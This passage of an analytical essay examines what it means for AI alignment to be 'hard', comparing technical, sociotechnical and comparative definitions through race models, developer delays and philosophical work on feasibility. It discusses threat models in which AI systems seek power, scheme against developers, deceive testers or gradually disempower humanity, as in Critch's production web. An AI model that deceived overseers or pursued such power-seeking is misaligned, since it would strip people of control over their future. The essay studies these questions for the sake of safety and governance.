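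The phrase "sociotechnical alignment" can add to the confusion because it usually has nothing to do with competitive races. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, use it to mean making AI behave in socially desirable ways, such as fairly and respectfully. They reviewed 281 papers on language technology and found that the most frequent label for the papers' goals was "underspecified". *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) comes closer to the question of difficulty. It contrasts the aim of faithfully carrying out operators' intentions with the wider aim of serving collective welfare, and notes that systems that achieve the first can still increase inequality or weaken democracy. A sociotechnical definition of difficulty can use either aim as its idea of success, so adopting it doesn't require a particular view of which behaviour is desirable.

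### The argument for counting everything

People usually ask how hard alignment is because they want to know whether AI will turn out well and what it would take to make that happen. An alignment method doesn't affect the outcome if nobody uses it. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) argues that no technical field is certain to help humanity, and that even alignment research can fail to help, depending on how people apply it.

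The difficulty of a real problem also seems to depend on the time available. Suppose miners are trapped with enough air for a week, and engineers need a month to dig a tunnel. Every step of the digging is routine, but nobody would call the rescue easy. It would be just as hard whether the air was running out naturally or because somebody else was using it.

These points support the sociotechnical definition to different degrees. The case of the miners shows that a deadline matters, but the technical definition can include one. We could ask how hard it is to find and apply a method within five years without asking whether anyone will be willing to use it. Defenders of the technical definition, such as Martin, already accept that an unused method won't keep people safe.

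The argument therefore rests on the idea that "difficulty" should include everything that stands between us and a safe outcome. This is a good reason for a government, which has to deal with the whole situation, to use the word broadly. It is a weaker reason for a researcher choosing between two training methods, who needs to know which one works.

### Risk, remedies and excuses

If difficulty covers everything between developers and a safe outcome, "alignment is hard" may mean little more than "catastrophe is likely". Nobody could then cite the difficulty of alignment as a reason to expect a catastrophe, because that would only restate the claim.

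A defender can reply that difficulty is what a safe outcome would require, while risk also depends on what people will do. If safety required twenty years of research and a treaty, and the world were on course to have both, the problem would be hard but the risk could be low. Greenblatt's view that risk depends heavily on people's effort assumes a distinction like this.

The reply works only if people estimate the requirements beforehand. Otherwise they would infer the difficulty from the outcome, calling the problem hard after any catastrophe and easy after any lucky escape. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives a similar warning about "misalignment". If people infer misalignment from harmful results, they can use it to explain any failure, and no evidence can count against the explanation. Großmann proposes specifying the intended behaviour in advance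 and judging the system against it.

We can do the same for difficulty. Before the race in the nine-month case, a forecaster could have said that safety required all six developers to accept a nine-month delay. If the holdouts' systems had then broken down by chance before harming anyone, the forecaster would still have been right that the problem was hard.

Another objection is that a single broad measure hides which remedy is needed. Suppose that in two worlds, safety requires both a working method and its use by every developer:

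| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a method (%) | 80 | 50 |
| Chance that everyone uses it, if found (%) | 50 | 80 |
| Chance of safety (%) | 40 | 40 |
| Chance of safety if use were certain (%) | 80 | 50 |
| Chance of safety if a method were certain (%) | 50 | 80 |

The worlds are equally hard by this measure, but a binding rule would help much more in world A, and research would help much more in world B. A government that knew only the 40 percent figure could easily choose the wrong intervention.

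The natural reply is to report the parts of the difficulty as well as the total, as people who take a broad view of AI risk often do. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, list unsafe development races as a hazardous social condition and discuss the deployment of misaligned systems under a separate heading. This answers the objection, but it is also a partial concession to the technical definition, because choosing a remedy requires the distinction that the broad use of "difficulty" removes.

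The parts can also be hard to separate, as the alignment tax and the teams' enmity were in the race model. A broad measure at least doesn't require separating them.

The objection about excuses is more serious. The two holdouts could say that the race made alignment too hard for them, but they helped to make it a race, and they chose to skip a method that four others used. Calling that choice an obstacle makes it sound like something that happened to them.

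One reply is that the holdouts' unwillingness is an obstacle for a regulator or the four careful developers, who have to plan for it, but a decision for the holdouts themselves. A developer can count its rivals' behaviour among its difficulties, but not its own reluctance. With this restriction, the sociotechnical definition doesn't excuse anyone, although a company could still exaggerate how much its rivals forced it to do.

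People can also use the technical definition as an excuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think people like to see safety as a property of models because it makes responsibility simple. A company would be liable if its model failed to meet its safety guarantees, and not otherwise. They argue that developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of harmful uses, just as they profit from beneficial ones, but that the law has no way to enforce this.

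Kroll and colleagues argue that looking at the whole system can prevent companies from shifting blame to whoever was nearest the accident. In 2018 an Uber test car failed to recognize a cyclist and killed her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. People who monitor an automated system tend to become complacent, so the driver was a poor safeguard that the company had chosen to rely on. But Kroll and colleagues also warn that when many people contribute to a system, it can become unclear who is responsible. The organizations they admire share safety work widely while making clear who is accountable for each decision. Someone who uses the sociotechnical definition can also keep accountability clear by saying which developer made which choice.

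### When every system does as it is told

In the nine-month case, the catastrophe happened because two developers didn't align their systems. A harder test for the sociotechnical definition is a case where every developer uses an alignment method that works and competition still leads to disaster.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story meant to show this. Companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that don't automate fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from human businesses. Goods become very cheap, and regulators can't follow what the companies are doing. By the time people realize that the companies aren't preserving human life in the long term, people depend on the companies too much to stop them.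 The companies eventually use up the farmland, water or oxygen that people need.

In other versions of the story, software replaces engineers before managers, or banks automate to keep up, but the ending is the same because slower companies lose out whichever jobs go first. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result regardless of who carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, which will probably arrive even if one person wanders off or somebody else takes the lead. Aligning or shutting down one company's system might therefore change little. Critch recommends both giving systems a stronger preference for human survival and reducing the pressure to produce.

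It is doubtful, however, that the systems in this story are aligned. In the discussion that followed, Christiano asked how companies that served their shareholders could destroy the shareholders' air and water. Critch replied with the example of an automated CEO that regularly checks its decisions with the board. The checks slow the company down, so the board orders the system to act without them. Every board does the same and wishes the others would stop. Critch considered such a system highly but imperfectly aligned. Christiano called it plainly misaligned, because alignment research tries to prevent systems from keeping their owners happy while drifting from what those owners want.

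This dispute is partly about what "alignment" means. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and worries about small faults that accumulate over many decisions. If a system has a 99.99 percent chance of getting each decision right, its chance of getting a million in a row right is practically zero. Christiano asks whether the system will return its owners' resources on request. On his reading, the production web is a failure of ordinary alignment, so alignment in that world would be hard even under the technical definition.

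They also disagreed about how strong the competition would be. Christiano thought that preserving human values would cost a company or country very little. He considered someone who saves 95 percent of their income in an economy where the average is 99 percent, and estimated that their share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the share would be multiplied by

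10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69,

so it would fall by only about 31 percent. Competition this weak would take a very long time to displace anyone. The calculation assumes, though, that nobody seizes the slower savers' property, and Christiano himself thought that war and insecure property rights were the more obvious dangers. Critch expected ruthless groups to gain faster, through advantages that were each too small to make rivals negotiate. He put the chance that a race of this kind would end in human extinction this century at 10 percent or more.

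*Gradual Disempowerment* is a cleaner test, because it depends less on any system having a hidden fault. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because they depend on human participation. About 60 percent of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does this work better, companies and governments that insist on human involvement will lose ground to those that don't, and people will gradually lose their influence.

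Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which can give less attention to their citizens. They think society could drift away from human interests even if each AI system followed its immediate instructions. Governments might not correct the problem, because automated companies could use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

Some experimental evidence suggests that AI models that behave well individually can behave worse as a group. Großmann describes work by Shen and colleagues, who used models trained to follow the ethical principles that Anthropic wrote for Claude. Organizations of several such models achieved business goals more effectively than single models but scored worse on ethics. As Großmann notes, this doesn't show that the individual models were perfectly aligned beforehand. Findings from a simulated company also may not apply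 to a whole society.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, humanity could lose control of its future even if every developer used a working alignment method with no alignment tax. Alignment would then be easy on the technical definition, and also on a sociotechnical definition that counted only the tax, the race between developers and the adoption of the method. It would be hard only on a definition that included everything between us and a safe outcome.

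But costs and competition would return in another form. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions and taxing AI-generated revenue. These measures would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, and the more they sacrificed, the stronger the incentive to evade them would be. If only some countries adopted them, the most powerful economies might be those whose people had lost the most influence. A better alignment method would not solve this, because the systems would already be following instructions. Countries would need an agreement, or a way to keep people in charge that sacrifices fewer of those benefits.

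The definition also leaves open what counts as a safe outcome. In the milder version of gradual disempowerment, people remain wealthy while AI systems make nearly all important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss of human potential. Yudkowsky, who would count any survivors as a success, would have to say that alignment had been solved.

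## Separating the size of the cost from the willingness to pay it

A developer may skip an alignment method because its cost is high, or because the developer won't accept even a small cost. The technical definition excludes this unwillingness, while the sociotechnical definition combines it with every other obstacle. Christiano and Carlsmith take positions in between, and consider both the cost and the unwillingness, but separately.

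In his 2019 talk on alignment, Christiano separated work that reduces the tax from work that gets developers to pay it. According to the EA Forum's summary of his view, researchers can reduce the tax by speeding up progress on kinds of AI they already know how to align, or by making existing kinds easier to align. Getting developers to pay it can mean persuading them one at a time or helping groups of them coordinate. In the nine-month case, shortening the delay to three months would reduce the tax, and a rule that bound all six developers would make them pay it.

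The distinction between reducing the alignment tax and paying it doesn't quite match the one between technical and policy work. In a comment on Christiano's overview of the talk, Shah separates policy work that improves our ability to pay technical taxes from policy work that helps society handle AI's effects. He counts detectors for machine-written text, which researchers built amid concern about publishing the language model GPT-2, as helping to pay the tax, although building them was technical work.

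### What nature sets and what people choose

In a series of essays from 2025, Carlsmith divides the challenge into a problem profile and a competence profile. The problem profile consists of the technical facts we face, which are uncertain but "set by Nature". They include which kinds of training produce systems that scheme against their developers, and how much competitiveness a developer loses by keeping an AI agent's reasoning legible to people. The competence profile is how well our civilization responds, and it has three main parts:

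- Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable systems safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to tell which systems would be dangerous.
- Capability restraint is the ability to hold back from building those systems.

Carlsmith compares the situation to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas if anyone touches them. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight for finding it, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

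On this account, the competitive disadvantage of legible reasoning is part of the problem, and a developer that refuses to accept it lacks restraint. However, the alignment tax doesn't fit entirely into the problem profile, because Carlsmith also says that safety progress reduces the burden of developing a given level of capability safely. If research can lower the tax, its size isn't fixed by nature.

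One way to reconcile these claims is to distinguish how far and how fast research can lower the tax, which is a fact about the problem, from how much research people choose to do. Suppose legible reasoning makes an agent 20 percent slower with present methods, and no method could get the slowdown below 5 percent. That 5 percent is part of the problem itself, while removing the other 15 points depends on research that people may or may not do.

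Carlsmith admits in a footnote that any particular "we" has limited control over our civilization's competence. A single company can do little to change most of the competence profile, because it can't choose how much its rivals spend on safety or whether they hold back. A world government could choose both. The line between what we face and what we choose therefore depends on who is choosing, even when everyone agrees about the technical facts.

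### How competitive safety has to be

Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* defines success by two goals. The first is safety, which means avoiding a loss of control in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, and become the dominant actors on the planet. The second is gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, which is far better than any human expert at nearly every intellectual task.

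In Carlsmith's sense, people solve the alignment problem if they achieve both safety and the benefits of superintelligence while building superintelligent agents and becoming able to use those agents' main beneficial abilities safely. They could instead avoid the problem by never building such agents, or "handle" it by building agents that they can use safely only for limited purposes, such as mathematical research. Carlsmith calls safety without the benefits a "costly non-failure" and would accept it if necessary.

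The second goal limits how large a tax a solution can impose. If a safe system took 1,000 times as long to answer as an unsafe one, people might not get the main benefits. Carlsmith distinguishes this tax on using a safe system from the tax on creating one. The nine-month delay is a tax on creation, and once it is over the aligned system may be as fast as any other. His definition therefore excludes some of the absurdly expensive methods that Martin's scale would admit, and it does not depend on what rivals would tolerate.

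Carlsmith considers a demanding standard called fully competitive safety, under which a developer could safely build the most powerful AI possible while keeping up with extremely incautious competitors. This would require an alignment tax close to zero. He settles for adequately competitive safety, which requires only that the tax be low enough, given the actual competitors, to avoid a loss of control.

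This weaker standard follows from the definition of safety. If nobody has lost control, the developers' approach must have been competitive enough for the rivals they had. Carlsmith also points out that nearly every developer has a reason to avoid losing control. A reckless developer may become more careful if it learns more about the danger, or if others share techniques that make caution easier.

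We can't tell whether a method is adequately competitive by examining the method alone. The method with the nine-month delay would have been adequate if all six developers had been like the careful four, but two were not, so it was inadequate.

Carlsmith does not count protecting the world from careless developers as part of solving alignment. In his sense, a developer can solve the problem even when a rogue system is already loose, or when reckless rivals are so powerful that a loss of control will soon follow. He wants to focus on technical questions, and he thinks this narrower definition fits ordinary usage, since "aligning your superintelligence is one thing, doing stuff with it is another". He also finds some ways of stabilizing the world frightening in themselves, especially those that involve heavy central control.

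The two positions are consistent because a developer only has to avoid a loss of control until it gains the benefits. But the verdict on the nine-month case then depends on timing. Suppose the careful developers will have superintelligent systems ready in month nine. They have failed if the holdouts' systems take over in month eight, but if the takeover comes in month ten, they have solved the alignment problem even though humanity loses control a month later.

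Carlsmith concedes that it sounds strange to say someone solved a problem and then failed on it later. He accepts this because the careful developers would at least have had safe, superintelligent help during that last month. They could have used it to persuade the holdouts to stop or to contain their systems, which is the kind of help he most wants from superintelligent AI.

### The comparison in Carlsmith's third premise

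The comparative definition of difficulty comes from Carlsmith's earlier report on power-seeking AI. Its third premise concerns highly capable systems that make plans and understand how power works. It predicts that systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would actually encounter, will be much harder to build than ones that would but are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway". Carlsmith gave this premise a probability of 40 percent, assuming that highly capable systems of this kind become possible and affordable to build by 2070 and that there are strong incentives to build them.

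Carlsmith was uncertain partly because the comparison is only with unsafe systems that somebody would want to release. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems in advance, and he didn't know how often a system would deceive developers who were watching for deception. Regulation, legal liability and public anger would also make doubtful systems less attractive. But a system might be so profitable that people misjudged how well they could control it, or competition might lead them to release it even though they knew it could be misaligned.

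Competition is therefore already part of the comparison, and Carlsmith's figures give a rough idea of its effect. In an appendix he drops the assumption of strong incentives and lowers the probability of the premise to 35 percent, because an unsafe system is less likely to seem attractive when people have little reason to build one. He had put the chance of strong incentives at 80 percent. If x is the probability of the premise without them, then

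0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × x = 0.35,

which gives x = 0.15. By this calculation, the chance that alignment is "much harder" is 15 percent in a world with weak incentives and 40 percent in a world with strong ones. Carlsmith calls his estimates unstable, and small changes in such round numbers would move x a long way. The two worlds might also differ technically, since weak incentives could mean that systems of this kind aren't very useful. But he explains the lower figure by what people would want to deploy, not by what engineers could build.

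A legislature could therefore make alignment easier, in the comparative sense, without changing any AI system. If it made companies pay for all the damage their systems caused, some unsafe systems would no longer be worth releasing, and safe ones would compare better with those that remained. People should count this improvement when estimating the risk, but not when estimating how much research is needed.

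### Whether a developer cannot pay or will not

A company that skips a costly method might say it could not afford it. To separate the cost from the willingness to pay, we need to know when that claim is true. Political philosophers have similarly asked whether a theory of justice is mistaken if it demands more of people than they will ever do.

Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, proposes that a person can do something if trying without giving up would tend to succeed. Someone who can't bring themselves to act may still be able to act in this sense. In one example, a doctor can't bring himself to work four more hours a week to help a dozen more patients, although he would do it for slightly more money. The political theorist David Wiens disputes that someone who can't will an action may still be able to do it, and Estlund (2015) defends the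 claim in *Reply to Wiens*. The two holdouts are an easier case, because nothing suggests that they struggled to make themselves wait. If they had tried to wait nine months and had not given up, they would have succeeded.

Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, uses the philosopher G. A. Cohen's distinction between how difficult an action is and how costly it is. Taking a friend from Oxford to Heathrow by bicycle is difficult, but it isn't costly if one likes the friend. Kissing a frog is easy but costly, because it's disgusting. Applying an alignment method may take difficult engineering, but the waiting in the nine-month case is more like kissing the frog. This supports the technical definition in not counting every sacrifice as a difficulty.

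Stemplowska also suggests that a person is merely unwilling to do something if some conceivable incentive would get them to try and they would then probably succeed. By this test, a company that won't wait nine months, but would for $500 billion, is unwilling. The reward has to come after the wait, because money in advance could also give the company the means to wait. A company that would run out of funds in the fifth month, and could not borrow against the reward, is unable to wait.

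Refusing out of sincere conviction doesn't make someone unable to act either. Stemplowska makes an exception to the incentive test for people who refuse because they think an action is wrong, since they may be able to do it even if no reward would persuade them. A developer might refuse every reward for waiting because it believes a dangerous government would then win the race, but it would still be able to wait.

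The harder case is a company that could survive the delay but would lose its lead. The philosopher David Lewis held that what someone "can" do depends on which facts we have in mind. In *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, Garrett (2026) describes this as the view that a person can do something relative to certain facts if doing it is compatible with them. Someone with an ordinary brain and voice can speak Finnish relative to those facts, but not relative to the further fact that they never learnt it. Garrett offers this as a counterexample if "compatible" means logically compatible, because speaking a language one never learnt involves no contradiction. Lewis's view therefore needs a stricter idea of compatibility, but a company's excuse that it "can't" delay can still be ambiguous in the way Lewis describes.

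Suppose a company has enough staff, money and computers to accept a nine-month delay, but is only one month ahead of rivals who will not wait. It can still accept the delay, but it would lose its lead. The claim that it can't accept the delay is true only if it means that the company can't do so and still win. In that case the company is choosing to win, and it is more accurate to call it unwilling to accept the delay than unable to.

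That doesn't settle whether the company is to blame. Estlund considers someone too afraid of heights to cross a glass bridge and save a life. The fear may excuse them for not crossing, even though they could have crossed and should have. Fear would be a weaker excuse if they could cross the same bridge to rescue a cat. Similarly, a developer that would accept a nine-month delay to redesign a product, but not to align it, could hardly blame its rivals.

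*The Concept of Feasibility* makes Lewis's point about political plans, recommending that anyone who asks whether a plan is feasible also ask "holding fixed what?" A small party that wants a new form of democracy may have no chance of winning a vote in the present parliament, and it has to take that into account when deciding whether to seek a vote. But it need not treat public opinion as fixed when deciding whether to campaign, because the campaign is meant to change public opinion. Similarly, a developer choosing next month's release date has to take its rivals' plans as given, but when it decides whether to support a binding rule for all developers, those plans are part of what it hopes to change.

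### One developer and all developers together

The size of the alignment tax can also depend on whether other developers bear it too. Suppose the leading developer is two months ahead when it learns of the nine-month method. If it waits alone, it falls seven months behind. If all six developers wait, it keeps its two-month lead, and the only loss is that everybody gets the new systems nine months later. That delay could be serious, especially for people who need medicines the systems would help discover, but it gives no developer an advantage over another.

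"Nine months" is therefore an incomplete description of the tax. A developer that waits alone loses nine months and also falls nine months behind the others. If all six wait, they lose only the time, unless a seventh developer is outside the arrangement. One developer can say that waiting would let the others overtake it, but the group can't use that excuse.

Waiting together may still be hard even if each developer is able to wait. Estlund accepts that a society can meet a standard only if its members are able to do their parts. So if one developer were unable to wait, the six could not all wait, but the fact that each is able doesn't show that the group is. Stemplowska illustrates this with a plan for everyone on the planet to touch their own nose next Tuesday. Each person who tried would succeed, yet it would be odd to call the plan feasible, and odder still to call it more feasible than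 a football team's plan for scoring a goal. Six developers are far fewer than eight billion people, but they would still have to agree on a start date and on what counts as waiting, and each would want to know whether the others had really stopped.

It also doesn't follow that each developer should wait regardless of what the others do. Estlund discusses Professor Procrastinate, who has a duty to accept and write a book review but will never write it if he accepts. Many people think he should therefore refuse, even though accepting and writing it would be best. The leader in the two-team race is in a similar position, because taking more precautions unilaterally can provoke the follower into undercutting it.

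### Four cases

Four versions of one story show where these definitions conflict, and where separating cost from willingness works well or badly. Each ends with two of six developers causing a catastrophe.

- **The neglected method** takes a day's work and very little computing power. Two developers never get round to using it.
- **The nine-month method** is the original case.
- **The rushed method** also delays a system by nine months, but only because the developers spent the previous six years racing. If they had worked steadily on the method during those years, the delay would be 17 days.
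- **The joint-pause method** uses a trusted AI system to check new ones, and it fails if anyone builds a system more capable than the checker. It therefore works only if all six developers stop for two years while researchers build a better checker. Two refuse to stop.

| Method | Technical definition | Sociotechnical definition | Comparative definition | Cost and willingness, kept separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
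| Neglected | Easy, once found | As hard as getting all six to use it | Not much harder to build safely | Tiny cost, but two developers don't pay it |
| Nine-month | Easy, once found | Hard | Depends on whether nine months is "much" | Nine months, which four pay and two don't |
| Rushed | Six years of research, whether or not anyone does it | Hard | Depends on the nine months, whatever caused them | Nine months now, but 17 days if people had paid for research earlier |
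| Joint-pause | Depends on whether the pause is part of the method | Hard | Much harder for one developer, who can't do it alone | No price is enough for one developer; two years for all six |

In the case of the neglected method, separating cost from willingness helps show what to change. Halving the day of work the method requires would achieve nothing, but an inspector with a checklist might have prevented the catastrophe. If routine inspection would have been enough, this world should also count as fairly easy under the sociotechnical definition, despite the catastrophe. Carlsmith's third premise would be false in this case, but he allows that a catastrophe could still happen, for example if someone deployed a dangerous system by accident.

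We can also easily describe the nine-month method in these terms. As in the race model, we still can't say how much of the risk to attribute to the delay and how much to the rivalry, but separating the two suggests a remedy for each.

### When earlier haste makes a method expensive

The rushed method causes more trouble because the size of the cost depends on what people were willing to do earlier. To see how, suppose that the delay starts at 36 months and that each year's worth of serious research halves it. After R years' worth of research, the delay in months is

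36 / 2^R.

The developers raced for six years and did only two years' worth of research, so the delay is 36/4, or nine months. Six years' worth would have reduced it to 36/64 of a month, about 17 days.

One could try to divide the nine months into a part inherent in the problem and a part caused by haste. Haste added almost eight and a half months compared with developers who had done all six years' worth of research, and six and three-quarter months compared with somewhat careful developers who had done four years' worth. No single division is correct, because the split depends on how much research we think people could reasonably have done. Some of that research may also have been impossible until more capable systems existed to study.

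We can still separate the two if we specify when the cost is measured. On the day the two holdouts decide, the delay is nine months, and they can't shorten it in time, however willing they are. For someone planning six years earlier, the formula is fixed but the amount of research is a choice. In Carlsmith's terms, the formula belongs to the problem profile and R to the competence profile. His third premise seems to use the later date. It concerns how hard safe systems will be to build by 2070, after whatever research people have done by then, and he remarks that fifty years is a long time to make progress.

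The dates also affect who can complain about the delay. If Professor Procrastinate accepts the review and starts it the night before it is due, he can truthfully say that he can't finish, but he could have if he had started earlier. A developer that neglected alignment research for six years is in the same position when it objects to the nine-month delay. A developer that joined the race last year faces the same delay but did much less to cause it.

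Christiano's two kinds of work also overlap here. A developer that moves engineers from capabilities to alignment, as Anthropic did recently, gives up some progress now in the hope of a lower tax later. Developers have to be willing to make that trade, and a close race discourages them. A race can therefore keep the tax high as well as make developers less willing to pay it.

### When the method needs everyone

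The joint-pause method is a problem for the technical definition because whether the method works depends on who uses it, and the definition assumes it doesn't. If the pause is part of the method, applying the method includes getting six rivals to stop, so the definition includes what it was supposed to leave out. If the pause is not part of the method, the method is only a checker that fails on more capable systems, and nobody has solved the technical problem.

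According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, favour a plan with this structure. They want a global pause followed by an effort to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people can work out how to align AI. The plan fails if somebody builds an uncontrollable system before those people are ready. Carlsmith treats the pause as a form of capability restraint and as a "waystation", a goal that makes later steps easier but doesn't complete them. This separates the pause from the technical work it makes possible, but nobody can say what that work would cost without assuming that everyone pauses.

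In this case, no delay by a single developer can solve the problem, whether it lasts two years or twenty. Persuading most of the others to pause isn't enough either. If each of the six independently had a 90 percent chance of keeping to the pause, the chance that all six would do so would be 0.9^6, or about 53 percent. With twenty developers, it would be about 12 percent.

Real decisions would not be independent. A developer would have less reason to continue if it could see that the others had stopped, and more if it suspected a rival of cheating. Inspections that let the developers watch one another might therefore raise the chance of success considerably, without changing the checker or the two-year wait.

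## What an easy world holds fixed

Inspections would change what developers do without making alignment easier. People who say "suppose alignment is easy" usually imagine an easier problem and developers who behave as they do now. But the two holdouts in the nine-month case skipped the method because it would have delayed them, and they might have used a quicker one. So the supposition is incomplete until we say how developers behave in the easy world.

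### Three readings of "suppose alignment is easy"

Imagine that the method delays a system by one day instead of nine months. What happens next depends on the reading:

- On the fixed-conduct reading, only the technical facts change. The two holdouts skip the method just as before, and the catastrophe still happens.
- On the responsive reading, incentives stay the same and conduct adjusts to the new facts. The holdouts want to win as much as ever, but one day is unlikely to decide the race, so they probably use the method.
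- On the all-favourable reading, an easy world is by definition one where the method costs little, rivalry is mild and everybody adopts what works. There are no holdouts, so there is no catastrophe.

The responsive reading is usually best for forecasting, since people take more precautions when precautions are easier to take. The fixed-conduct reading suits developers whose behaviour depends little on how hard precautions are, such as the two that never got round to using the neglected method. We can't use the all-favourable reading to find out whether easy alignment would keep people safe, because it assumes that they would be safe.

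Even "conduct stays the same" is ambiguous. In the two-team race, the leader gives up 0.4 units of capability to reach a safety level of 0.4. Suppose the same level of safety now requires giving up half as much capability. If the leader still aims for 0.4, the risk of disaster stays at 60 percent. If it still gives up 0.4 units, it reaches a safety level of 0.8 and the risk falls to 20 percent. Real companies could do either. One might stop working on safety once its model passes a certain set of tests, while another might always spend six weeks on it.

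People who expect alignment to happen "by default" also differ over what they hold fixed. *Different senses of alignment by default* distinguishes a strong sense, in which a misaligned superintelligence may be impossible, from two weaker ones. In the "semi-weak" sense, misaligned systems are possible, but ordinary market incentives stop companies from deploying dangerous ones. In the "weak" sense, preventing such deployment also requires normal levels of concern among employees, existing social norms and the policies governments would adopt anyway. The post also describes the less optimistic views that alignment is tractable with special effort and that it is intractable unless the world radically curtails AI development.

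Only the strong sense is purely a claim about AI. The semi-weak and weak senses are versions of the responsive reading, because they predict what developers will do under existing incentives. The same method could be enough by default when competition is mild but need special effort when it is intense.

A forecast in the weak sense can also undermine itself. If a government cancels planned rules because it hears that alignment will happen by default, it removes some of the policies the forecast relied on. Forecasters can avoid this confusion by stating what policy response they assume. The post's example is the analyst Liron Shapira, whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe assumes no special policy response.

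### An easier method and a closer rival

On the responsive reading, making alignment easier may not make anyone safer. In the race model, the leader chooses a safety level of D/(ke), up to a maximum of 1, where D is its lead, k is the alignment tax and e is the enmity between the teams. With the earlier lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, halving the tax doubles the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.8.

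The lead may shrink, however. Suppose cheaper safety lets a new company enter the race because it no longer needs a large safety team. The newcomer is only 0.1 behind the leader, half as far back as the old follower. The leader now chooses

s = 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4,

and the risk is 60 percent again. The old follower no longer affects the leader's choice. It could draw level only by taking no precautions, and a victory that was certain to end in disaster would be worth nothing to it.

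| What changes | Price (k) | Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Safety chosen | Risk of disaster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60 |
| Safety is half as costly | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20 |
| The lead also halves | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60 |
| The lead falls to a quarter | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80 |
| The lead stays and enmity halves | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

When enmity is unchanged, safety improves only if the alignment tax falls by a larger proportion than the lead. On the technical definition, alignment becomes easier in every row after the first, because engineers sacrifice half as much to make a system equally safe. On the sociotechnical definition, alignment is no easier when the lead halves and harder when the lead falls to a quarter of its original size. Under the all-favourable reading, only the last row is an easy world.

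*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of a think tank, recommends a shared library of ready-made safety techniques that developers such as the French company Mistral could adopt easily. The library would save a lot of time for safety teams at smaller companies, which often have only a handful of people. According to the essay, this should raise standards across the industry. But a company that used the saved time to improve its models' capabilities would also get closer to the leader.

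A library alone is unlikely to halve anyone's lead, because smaller companies probably lack computing power more than they lack safety staff. Alignment techniques that improve the product, as human feedback did, could have a larger effect, because a more profitable market attracts competitors. They could also improve developers' conduct. Anthropic hoped in 2023 that showing how alignment research makes models more valuable would encourage developers to invest more in safety.

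### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic's optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios are clearer about the technical facts than about what developers do. Anthropic describes the optimistic scenario as one where there is very little chance that safety failures will cause a catastrophe, and where existing techniques are already largely sufficient for alignment. The second condition implies the first only if developers use those techniques. That was a fairly safe assumption about human feedback, which companies had commercial reasons to use. If the sufficient technique had instead been as slow as the one in the nine-month case, developers might not have used it, and there could have been more than a very small chance of catastrophe.

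In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic divides this scenario into "medium-easy" worlds, where researchers can make a lot of progress by refining techniques like Constitutional AI, and "medium-hard" ones, where the best hope seems to be working out how models function internally. Anthropic writes that success is possible "with enough focused work", but whether anybody will do enough is a question about conduct. On the fixed-conduct reading, safety depends on whether developers' present efforts are enough, while on the responsive reading it also depends on how much time competition leaves them.

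Anthropic treats races as a separate source of risk. It warns that rapid progress may set off competition that leads companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy systems, and that the resulting disruption could make careful development harder. It expects the technical and social risks to compound each other. If so, two intermediate worlds with the same technical facts could have very different chances of catastrophe.

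Developers' conduct matters even more in the pessimistic scenario, where nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people. The world could still be safe if nobody built one. On the fixed-conduct reading, developers carry on and lose control. On the responsive reading, even a selfish developer would have a reason to stop if it understood the danger, but Anthropic thinks the signs may be sudden and hard to spot. It therefore recommends acting as though we may be in this scenario until there is enough evidence that we are not. A pessimistic world with a reliable ban on such systems could be safer than an intermediate one with six developers racing.

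A later text on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes how a developer might discover that alignment is intractable. The developer audits a system while building it, looks for the cause of any misalignment, undoes some of the later training and tries again. If it keeps failing in consistent ways, it changes its plans and explains as well as it can why alignment doesn't seem tractable. Its conclusion will depend partly on how many attempts it has time for. A developer with time for only two may release the second system because nothing looks wrong, even though twenty attempts might have shown that it couldn't solve the problem.

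### Why misuse would matter more in an easy world

In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, Martin assumes that somebody will build transformative AI and claims that the risk of people misusing aligned systems doesn't depend on how hard those systems were to align. Misuse is therefore a relatively bigger problem when alignment is easier. In easy worlds, he would devote more resources to misuse, structural risks, economic effects and geopolitics.

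Suppose that misuse has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any world, and that misalignment has a 45 percent chance in a hard world and a 1 percent chance in an easy one. Ignoring the chance that both happen, misuse accounts for a tenth of the risk in the hard world and five sixths in the easy world. Misuse is equally dangerous in both, but in the easy world spending on it can remove up to 5 percentage points of risk, compared with at most 1 for spending on alignment.

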